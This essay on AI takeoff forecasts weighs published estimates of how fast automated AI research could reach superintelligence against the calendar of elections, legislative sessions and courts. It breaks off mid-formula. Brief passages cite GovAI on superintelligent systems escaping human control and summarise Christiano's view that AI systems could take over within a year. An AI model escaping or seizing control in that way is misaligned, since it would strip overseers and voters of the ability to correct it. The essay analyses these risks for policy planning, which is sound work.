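# AI Takeoff Speed and the Calendar of Democratic Government

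## The two timescales being compared

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. Nobody knows whether such a period will come, and researchers who expect one disagree about whether it would last months or many years. In a democracy, voters, legislators, budget-makers and judges get their chances to change policy at publicly known intervals. Comparing the two timescales partly means counting which of these scheduled chances would fall within a takeoff of a given length and which would come after it.

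### How automated research could produce a jump

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would also beat them at designing machines. He called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". The current version of the idea requires only that AI be good enough at AI research to stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines full automation this way.

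Part of the case for a fast takeoff rests on the number of researchers, as GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) explains. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, but a company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help to build better successors. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems already did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the company for eleven weeks and found its models improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR credited AI with most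 but not all of the increase, so AI's help with research presumably speeds up progress by a somewhat smaller factor. Humans still direct the work, and sceptics such as Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, regard the idea of AI building its own successors as speculative.

Whether a speed-up in AI progress turns into a jump depends on what happens once humans are no longer involved in the research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models a cycle in which better AI supplies more research labour, which produces better software and so better AI. The cycle is slowed because improvements get harder to find once the easy ones have been made, and because the computing power available for experiments doesn't automatically grow with the number of researchers. If doubling research effort more than doubles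 the software's efficiency, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last. If it less than doubles efficiency, progress gets an initial boost and then slows down.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes how AI could improve software, chip design and the building of chip factories, and gives a delay for each. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Getting a better chip design into factories and producing enough of the new chips to matter takes many months. Building new factories takes years. A software intelligence explosion, a takeoff driven by AI improving algorithms and data without needing more hardware, is therefore the type most likely to fit between two elections.

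### Where a takeoff starts and ends

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an explicit test for each of its milestones. Several of the milestones depend on "research taste", or skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All of an AI company's coding work | With 5% of the company's computing power and no human coders, work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI |
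| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace all of the company's human AI researchers, including their choice of experiments | Matches the research taste of a staff made up entirely of people as good as its top researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far outdo the best human AI researcher | Its lead over the top researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
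| Superintelligence | Do much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could do the same jobs with a lead over the best human twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder milestone more plainly, as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

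The forecasters measure "twice the lead" in standard deviations on the bell curve of human researchers. If a company's top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the superintelligent AI researcher must be six above the top researcher, or nine above the median. No human is close to nine, so nobody could confirm the milestone by comparing the system with a person. The forecasters also call their translation from research ability to general ability very rough. A legislature would therefore struggle to recognise the end of a takeoff on the day it happened, even though analysts can define it.

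Published takeoff durations are measured between different milestones. The AI Futures Project now counts from the automated coder to superintelligence. In its earlier forecast, made for the scenario *AI 2027*, it counted from a "superhuman coder", which had to match the company's best programmer while working thirty times as fast and in thirty times the numbers. That standard is harder to meet, so the count starts later. Davidson and Houlden start counting when AI can replace each human researcher with thirty equally capable systems, each thinking at thirty times human speed, for 900 times the labour. They judge this milestone closer to the superhuman coder than to *AI 2027*'s superhuman researcher.

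Whether voters get a say during a takeoff can depend on which milestone marks its start. Suppose an automated coder arrives in January 2028, a superhuman AI researcher in January 2029 and superintelligence in July 2029. The takeoff lasts eighteen months and includes a presidential election if it is measured from the automated coder, but it lasts six months and includes no federal general election if it is measured from the superhuman researcher.

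The end points differ even more. Davidson and Houlden ask how many years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in one calendar year, not how long it would take to reach superintelligence. "Three years in one" is a speed, so converting it to a duration requires knowing how much progress is needed. Their discussion suggests that roughly six years' worth of progress might produce AI researchers whose lead over the top human expert is about three times that expert's lead over a median expert. That would meet the AI Futures Project's threshold for a superintelligent researcher if the two groups measure such gaps in the same way, which they may not. Six years of progress would take two years at a steady three times the old pace, and about seven months at ten times. The pace would not be steady, so these figures illustrate scale and are not forecasts. The model also holds computing power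 constant and assumes that software accounted for half of past progress, so three years of AI progress equals six years of software progress, and confusing the two produces an error of a factor of two.

Davidson and colleagues use another period, the handover from human-driven to AI-driven research. It begins when adding 1% more AI workers speeds up research by a tenth as much as adding 1% more human workers would, and it ends when that fraction reaches nine-tenths. They acknowledge that these cut-offs are arbitrary. The handover ends around the point where takeoff begins under other people's definitions, so a forecast of a slow handover is no evidence against a fast takeoff after it.

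### Arrival date and duration

When a takeoff begins and how long it lasts are separate questions, but public argument about AI tends to conflate them. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This revision changes who is likely to be in office when the automated coder arrives, but it is not by itself evidence of how many months separate the automated coder from superintelligence.

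The arrival date of automated research and the speed of takeoff may be linked, though it isn't clear in which direction. In the AI Futures Project's model, early arrival tends to go with a fast takeoff because the same assumptions lead to both. Kokotajlo has doubts about this, and suggests that if automated research arrives late, companies will have accumulated vast computing power by then and the takeoff could be extremely fast. Someone who thinks automated research is fifteen years off can reasonably say that there is more time to prepare, but can't infer that institutions will have more time once it starts.

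Whether an election falls within a takeoff depends on when in the electoral cycle the takeoff begins and how long it lasts. Americans elect the House of Representatives every 24 months. A six-month takeoff that begins at a random moment has a one in four chance of containing a House election, and a twelve-month takeoff has a one in two chance. An election is certain only if the takeoff lasts at least 24 months. In general, the chance is the length of the takeoff divided by the interval between elections or other scheduled opportunities, up to a maximum of one.

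### Why democracies fix the dates in advance

A government that could hold elections whenever it chose would avoid this problem but have a worse one, since it could put off facing voters indefinitely. The political scientist Juan Linz, in *Democracy's Time Constraints* (1998), described democracy as government *pro tempore*, or for a limited time. The people in power hold it until a known date, and then they have to ask voters for it again. *Democracy and time*, published in the same journal that year, listed the force of such "institutional time rules" among the questions that research on political time had yet to address.

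Above all, the election date protects losers' willingness to accept defeat. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, models elections as a coin toss. The winner takes more than half of what is at stake, but not all of it, and then decides whether to hold another toss. The loser decides whether to accept the result or rebel. A winner would do better in the short run by never tossing again, but may do better in the long run by leaving peacefully than by provoking violent resistance. A loser who expects another toss has a reason to wait for it. The arrangement needs no outside enforcer as long as both sides expect to take turns.

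Fixed legislative sessions similarly restrain the people in power, who cannot delay them at will. Charles I governed England from 1629 to 1640 without calling a Parliament, and in 1641 Parliament responded with an act requiring it to meet at least once every three years, whether or not the king wished it.

The timetable is also hard to shorten. In *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), Linz criticized presidential systems as rigid because a president's fixed term leaves little room to adjust when circumstances change, whereas a parliament can bring down a prime minister between elections. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, includes rigid institutional schedules among its concerns about AI. It argues that speeding up technology while leaving everything else alone has the same effect as slowing everything else down. At ten times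 the historical pace, people would face a normal century's change as if they were awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. By the same reckoning, a four-year term would hold forty years' worth of change.

### From noticing a problem to a rule in force

An election or a court date during the takeoff is only one step in correcting a problem. Somebody first has to notice the problem. Then voters go to the polls, or an injured party files suit. The winners take office and make a decision, or the court hears the case and rules. Finally, an agency or a company has to carry out the decision. Each step waits for the one before it, so the delays add up. The correction lag is the time from the scheduled opportunity until a rule or order takes effect.

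That lag begins only after people notice a change, and they may be slow to notice one in AI research. The acceleration at Anthropic came from internal models that the public could not try. Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping rival developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that outsiders and policymakers find it hard to tell how fast AI is progressing inside the companies.

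These delays quickly reduce the odds. A six-month takeoff has a one in four chance of containing a House election, but members elected in November take their seats in January, about two months later. For the new House to act before the takeoff ends, the election has to fall in the first four months, which lowers the chance to one in six. If the public also needs two months to notice that anything is happening, the election has to fall in the third or fourth month, and the chance drops to one in twelve. Even this assumes that a new law is in force on the day the members are sworn in, which is far too optimistic.

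A sitting Congress can change its mind in any week it meets, without waiting for an election. In November 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, and Representative Yassamin Ansari's reply, in effect, that action could not wait for 2027. She was demanding action from the members then in office, since the next Congress would not sit until January.

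An election can replace officials who refuse to change course, but only on its date. A sitting legislature can act sooner, but nothing forces it to, and the members who would have to reverse a policy are often the ones who chose it. Courts fall somewhere in between, because they cannot begin until someone sues but must then give the parties an answer. Counting only elections therefore understates government's ability to correct course, while counting every day of a legislative session overstates it.

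### What changes if correction comes late

Most policies still work when they come late. A government that raises a tax two years late loses only two years of revenue. A late response to takeoff might not work, because of who would hold the new capability in the meantime. Davidson and colleagues expect a software intelligence explosion to concentrate power strongly in the owners of AI chips and algorithms. They expect less concentration from an explosion that also needed new factories, because factories would spread the gains across a wider industrial base. GovAI warns that an explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, which could erode checks and balances between companies, states and branches of government. GovAI also raises the possibility that superintelligent systems escape human control altogether, in which case the AI systems themselves would hold the capability.

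Forethought's paper infers that some safeguards, including agreements to share power, are feasible only if people make them beforehand. How far later correction could succeed is disputed, and would depend a good deal on how many separate parties still had their own advanced AI. But the worry concerns what keeps the electoral calendar working. The winners in Przeworski's coin toss leave office partly because staying would provoke damaging resistance. A winner whose AI systems could easily put down any resistance no longer has that reason to leave, whatever date the constitution sets for the next election.

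## The case that the jump takes months

A takeoff would be over in months if automated researchers worked much faster than human ones and kept up the pace until AI was far beyond any human expert. A tenfold speed-up that fades after five weeks gains a company only about a year of progress, while a small but lasting speed-up might take a decade to produce AI better than the best humans. Forecasting the length of a takeoff therefore requires estimating how large the speed-up is at first and whether it then grows or shrinks.

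### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden begin their simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the day a company deploys AI that can do all of its research. They assume that nobody pauses the work to understand the results, check that development is safe or assess the legal risk. The simulation also requires estimates of the initial speed-up, the returns to further research effort, and how much further software can improve before it reaches a limit.

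Full automation, as Davidson and Houlden define it, gives the company 900 times as much research labour but not 900 times the progress, because experiments still need chips and researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's efforts. In the paper's simplest calculation, having thirty times as many researchers makes software improve 2.8 times as fast, and having each of them think thirty times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, so software improves about fifteen times as fast overall. Five AI researchers surveyed gave guesses that imply software progress would be ten times as fast, or 28 times when they estimated the sources of improvement one at a time. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of eight, with a range of two to 32. They set the median lower than most of their evidence suggests because weaker AI may have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives.

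Whether progress keeps accelerating after the initial speed-up depends on a number Davidson and Houlden call *r*, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one. The best data come from computer vision, where the research group Epoch AI estimated *r* at about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden raise this to 4, because better software also makes AI more capable and because companies keep improving a model after its main training run. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger hardware to find new methods for, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as the field matures. This median is only just above one, and reducing it by a fifth would put it below. They treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as possible, which makes acceleration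 about 60% likely.

The length of each doubling follows from the one before:

*next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))*

Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of software progress by 2^*p*. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of *p* is 0.3, so twice as many researchers make software improve only about 23% faster. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting as a doubling any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. An eightfold speed-up cuts that time to about eleven days. Each later doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before if *r* is 1.2, or about 12% less if *r* is 2.5. In the second case, the pace of progress doubles after every five or six software doublings.

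Software can't keep improving for ever, and in the simulation *r* falls towards zero as it nears its limits. To guess where these are, Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI to automate research fully takes 10^28 arithmetic operations to train. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24, so AI could become roughly ten thousand times more efficient before it learned with as little computation as a person. It could then go further, since people see little data, spend most of their lives on things other than AI research and have to coordinate through language. Allowing for uncertainty, the two gaps total six to sixteen factors of ten. AI developers have recently gained about one factor of ten a year from hardware and software combined, so this equals six to sixteen years of progress at the recent rate. This estimate of the limits is the shakiest part of the model. Epoch found no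 case in which training efficiency had risen by much more than a factor of a hundred.

The middle column below shows the odds from running the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. The right-hand column shows the odds from a variant in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. Davidson and Houlden gave this variant more generous values for *r* and for the distance to the limits, which presumably explains its higher odds. All figures are rounded to one significant digit, the most precision they think the results support.

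| Progress at recent rates | Sudden automation | Gradual build-up |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years' worth within 1 year | 60% | 60% |
| More than 3 years' worth within 4 months | 40% | 50% |
| More than 10 years' worth within 1 year | 20% | 30% |
| More than 10 years' worth within 4 months | 10% | 20% |

The 60% in the top row can largely be explained without runaway feedback. Three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress, so an initial speed-up of six is enough if it lasts a year. About 60% of Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up lies above six. Someone who doubts that AI research would keep accelerating can therefore still accept the first row, as long as they don't expect progress to slow much within the year. The ten-year row is far more demanding, because it requires software to be more than ten factors of ten from its limits and returns to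 stay high until it is close to them.

One objection is that training a new leading model takes three months, which seems to leave little room for three years of progress in four months. Davidson and Houlden answer that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the model more capable. If training time has to halve whenever the pace of research doubles, that takes one extra doubling of software on top of the five or so that the faster pace already required. When they reran the simulation with this extra doubling included, the odds hardly changed.

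These odds are for the size of the jump in a single year, so estimating how long the whole jump takes also requires guessing how much progress separates full automation from superintelligence. OpenAI went from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT in three years, and from there to its reasoning model o3 in three more. If one more step of that size, starting from AI as good as top experts at AI research, is enough to reach superintelligence, then a takeoff of less than a year is more likely than not on these estimates. If it takes three such steps, a takeoff that short is unlikely.

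Growth in computing power would make the jump larger than these odds suggest. Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Even so, their view is moderate among people who take the intelligence explosion seriously. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a transition of days or weeks was plausible.

### Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last

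The AI Futures Project forecasts the time between milestones directly. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published its best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, in April 2025. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI that can do almost everything, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

For the takeoff in that scenario, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, and then how much AI would shorten that time. They expected the superhuman coder to speed up research about fivefold, and their superhuman AI researcher, which they assumed would exist in large numbers and think very fast, to speed it up about 417-fold. Ten years of human work would take two years at the lower figure and about nine days at the higher one. In their simulation the speed-up rises gradually between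 milestones, so the early gaps tend to take most of the time. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that their own model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median one in *AI 2027*.

The AI Futures Project replaced this method in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. In the new model, automated coding helps a lot at first, but further improvements in coding soon matter little because even a company with unlimited coders has a limited number of chips for experiments. Progress then depends mainly on research taste. Good ideas get harder to find as research advances, but AI also gets better at finding them, and the speed of takeoff depends largely on which effect is stronger.

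The forecasters sum up this contest in a ratio, *b*. If research is fully automated and only research taste is improving, *b* is the time AI takes to double its speed-up of research, divided by the time the previous doubling took. When *b* is below one, each doubling takes less time than the last. The *AI 2027* forecast implied a *b* of about 0.7. The new model's median settings give 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how fast AI gains research taste. The forecasters based that estimate on how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures.

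A small difference in *b* has a large effect once the doublings add up. Suppose the first doubling takes three months:

| Doublings completed | Speed-up relative to the start | Months elapsed at *b* = 0.7 | Months elapsed at *b* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4 times | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 8 times | 6.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 16 times | 7.6 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 8.3 | 22.3 |
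| 10 | 1,024 times | 9.7 | 77.9 |

The first five doublings take about eight months if *b* is 0.7 and about 22 months if it is 1.2. The next five add less than a month and a half at 0.7, and more than four and a half years at 1.2. If software could improve without limit, any number of doublings at 0.7 would take no more than ten months in total, but real limits would stop the doublings at some point. The table also shows that the two kinds of takeoff would be hard to tell apart early on. They are identical after three months, and after six and a half months the faster one has completed three doublings and the slower one almost two.

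Since nobody knows *b*, the forecasters ran the model with many settings. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and *b* was below *AI 2027*'s value of 0.7 in 17%. Yet the model gives a 38% chance of getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence as fast as the median in *AI 2027*. The two 38% figures match by coincidence. Fast takeoffs are more common than low values of *b* because the full model also lets computing power grow and coding improve, so a company can reach superintelligence quickly even when research taste alone wouldn't get it there.

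Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the model as a starting point for his own odds. With his settings, it gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the automated coder, and a 43% chance that it would arrive in less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly to account for two effects the model leaves out. He expects AI to also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and he thinks companies with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

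In December 2025, one of the leading forecasters of a fast takeoff still thought it more likely than not that superintelligence would arrive over a year after the automated coder, and gave a 40% chance that the gap would exceed three years. Like him, his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo adjusted the model's results towards faster takeoffs. But Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates, and he expected little new evidence on takeoff speed in the following year.

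### METR's study at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published some evidence on how far AI had sped up research at Anthropic. It had worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

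METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, using AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Overall, METR judged that the models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The estimated acceleration depends on which models are counted. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7 times. METR's estimate, a few weeks later, was higher because it added newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express reports that there were three of these models and that they finished training between July and October. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures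 from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain, though the people who made that judgement had seen the internal evidence. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it was not yet doing research entirely by itself.

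Employees gave much higher numbers when asked about their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much. The twelvefold figure could still be consistent with the doubling, since with Davidson and Houlden's median settings, twelve times as many researchers would make software improve only about twice as fast.

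METR's finding on bottlenecks is its most important one for judging how long a takeoff would last. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of any obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data large enough to stop further progress over the next twelve months. METR also said that it lacked confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, as the commentator thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders are badly placed to check the conclusion.

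METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on questions where its own team partly disagreed, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

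The benchmarks could overstate or understate the pace of AI progress. They consist largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is. But if AI takes over more research tasks, the acceleration could increase. The main dispute with those who expect a slower takeoff is over how much weight to give bottlenecks and studies of AI in ordinary workplaces.

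The study also bears on whether outsiders would learn of an acceleration in time. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes the review as saying that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration under way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, concluded from their report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

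METR measured how fast one company improves its models while humans still run the research. It did not measure *r* or *b*, which describe what happens after humans stop running it. The findings support the case for a short takeoff mainly by making its first step more credible. AI help probably speeds up AI progress at a leading company, and within a year the effect has grown from hard to detect to nearly a doubling.

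### Forecasts after the study

The AI Futures Project reacted within a week. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's forecasts were only slightly earlier than before. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, then gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately and substantially slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

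The AI-attributable acceleration implied by METR's figures influenced the forecasters most. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure the forecasters use. That figure put the real world about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, made less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large in November 2026 was less than 4%.

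The forecasters then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help with research per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
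| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, and an error in those would move several dates at once. The February date also depends on the acceleration assumed for the months before the study. If the forecasters keep only simulations in which the acceleration was 1.2-fold in May as well as 1.7-fold in November, the date moves later, because the acceleration grows more slowly in those simulations than in a typical one that fits only the November figure.

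These forecasts are mostly about when automated research arrives, but they also have implications for how long takeoff lasts. If a superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI both arrive in 2027, less than twelve months separate them. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson, which puts superintelligence about a year away if software improvements can sustain an explosion without more hardware. The AI Futures Model links early automation to a short takeoff, so news that automation is close is some evidence that takeoff will be short. Among the December 2025 simulations that produced a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a lower *b* than *AI 2027*, compared with 17% of all simulations.

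This revision is tentative. The forecasters published in a hurry and said that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions. They found no firm explanation for why their model had done so badly, so it is risky to rely on a filtered version of it for the next step. The result also depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is 1.3 times, the low end of what METR considered plausible, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI makes progress only about 1.24 times as fast. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so this low-end result would not have surprised him.

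Paul Christiano's reaction attracted attention because he had been a well-known advocate of a slow takeoff, and his essay *Takeoff speeds* is a standard statement of that view. After the METR study, he gave three days of talks and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to thezvi's summary in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. AI systems might seize control well before they reached superintelligence, so a takeover in that time would not require a complete takeoff. According to the same summary, Patel also moved his forecast earlier.

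thezvi considers these revisions right in direction but worries that some people have gone too far and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down. Much of the new evidence, he argues, only confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their own pace. He also warns against plans that work only if the crucial events come in 2027, because a small change in the rate of acceleration can shift the dates a long way.

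## The case that it takes years, or that no jump comes

Some researchers accept that automated research could lead to superintelligence, but think it would take one to ten years, because experiments need scarce computing power and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Others doubt that AI will cause runaway progress, however much it helps with research.

### From partial to full automation

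In 2023, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by value, to being able to do all of them as well as a human professional. Assuming AI gets that far by 2100, he gave a 25% chance that this would take less than one year, a 50% chance of less than three, and an 80% chance of less than ten. He therefore thought it more likely than not that it would take between one and ten years.

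How long takeoff lasts depends on how much harder the last tasks are for AI than the first. Davidson's best guess was that the last tasks would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during this period and might grow a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase takes nearly six years at fivefold annual growth and two years at a hundredfold.

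He saw reasons for both a small gap and a large one. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, so a modest increase in scale might separate AI that can do a few jobs from AI that can do nearly all of them. But computers are already far better than people at tasks that depend on memory or extensive practice, and they might do a fifth of the economy's work long before they could do the rest. Simple machines may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without bringing anyone close to full automation.

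Davidson's forecast looks slower if it covers only AI research. He gave a 10% chance that going from 20% to full automation of that research would take less than a year, a 30% chance that it would take less than three years, and a 70% chance that it would take less than ten. This period starts earlier because he expected AI to take over research tasks before most other work.

These figures are weaker evidence for a slow takeoff than they appear. Davidson stopped counting roughly where many other forecasters start, at AI that matches human professionals. He thought the remaining step to superintelligence would probably take less than a year unless humanity chose to go slower. In 2023, then, he expected a run-up of several years followed by a short jump. The run-up may have already begun. He guessed that AI would be speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8 when it started, and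 the AI Futures Project estimates from METR's study that the factor at Anthropic is 1.7.

He expected businesses to adopt AI more slowly than its abilities grew. If the AI did what people intended, he thought businesses would take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%. Voters could still be seeing the early stages of adoption when a few companies already had AI that could do everything.

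METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa (February 2026), uses eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model uses 33. Changing just one of those 33, which governs whether the length of tasks AI can do grows ever faster, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

In Kwa's model, AI does a fraction *f* of research tasks and people concentrate on the rest:

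*research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ*

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, and the exponents α and ζ set how strongly output responds to each. Human labour goes twice as far when AI does half the tasks, and a hundred times as far when AI does 99% of them. Kwa assumed that *f*, the share of tasks AI does, never reaches one, so people always slow the work to some extent. He also assumed that software gets harder to improve as it gets better.

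The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times its earlier level. Kwa chose several conservative assumptions and still concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

Kwa forecast a date, not how long takeoff would last. His model leaves out improvements in research taste, and he warned that takeoff could be faster than the model implies if taste makes AI development far more efficient. He put automation at 25% to 50% in January 2026, so his forecast still allows more than six years for it to reach 99%.

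METR's later study fits that starting point badly. In Kwa's model, AI would have to do at least 78% of the tasks to make research 1.7 times as fast, even with α at the top of his range. Either automation advanced much faster in 2026 than he expected, or labour matters more than he assumed, or METR's estimate is too high.

### The computing bottleneck

In 2024, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicted that hundreds of millions of automated researchers would fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. But they would all have to share the same chips for their experiments.

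AI companies have enough researchers but too little computing power for experiments, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. The article quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the computing power would make the programme about five times as fast. If ten times the computing power and ten times the labour together would give ten times the output, this guess implies that ten times the labour alone would only double output.

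Labour can partly make up for a lack of computing power. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments, run smaller ones or work on problems that need few of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this goes, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the baseline version, labour could readily replace computing power. The other version allowed for the growing size of leading models, and so of the experiments needed to improve them. In that version, labour and computing power were complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other.

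Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which a number ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. Set today's labour and computing power both to one, and give them weights of 0.3 and 0.7, in line with the Gemini researcher's guess:

*research output = (0.3 × L^ρ + 0.7 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

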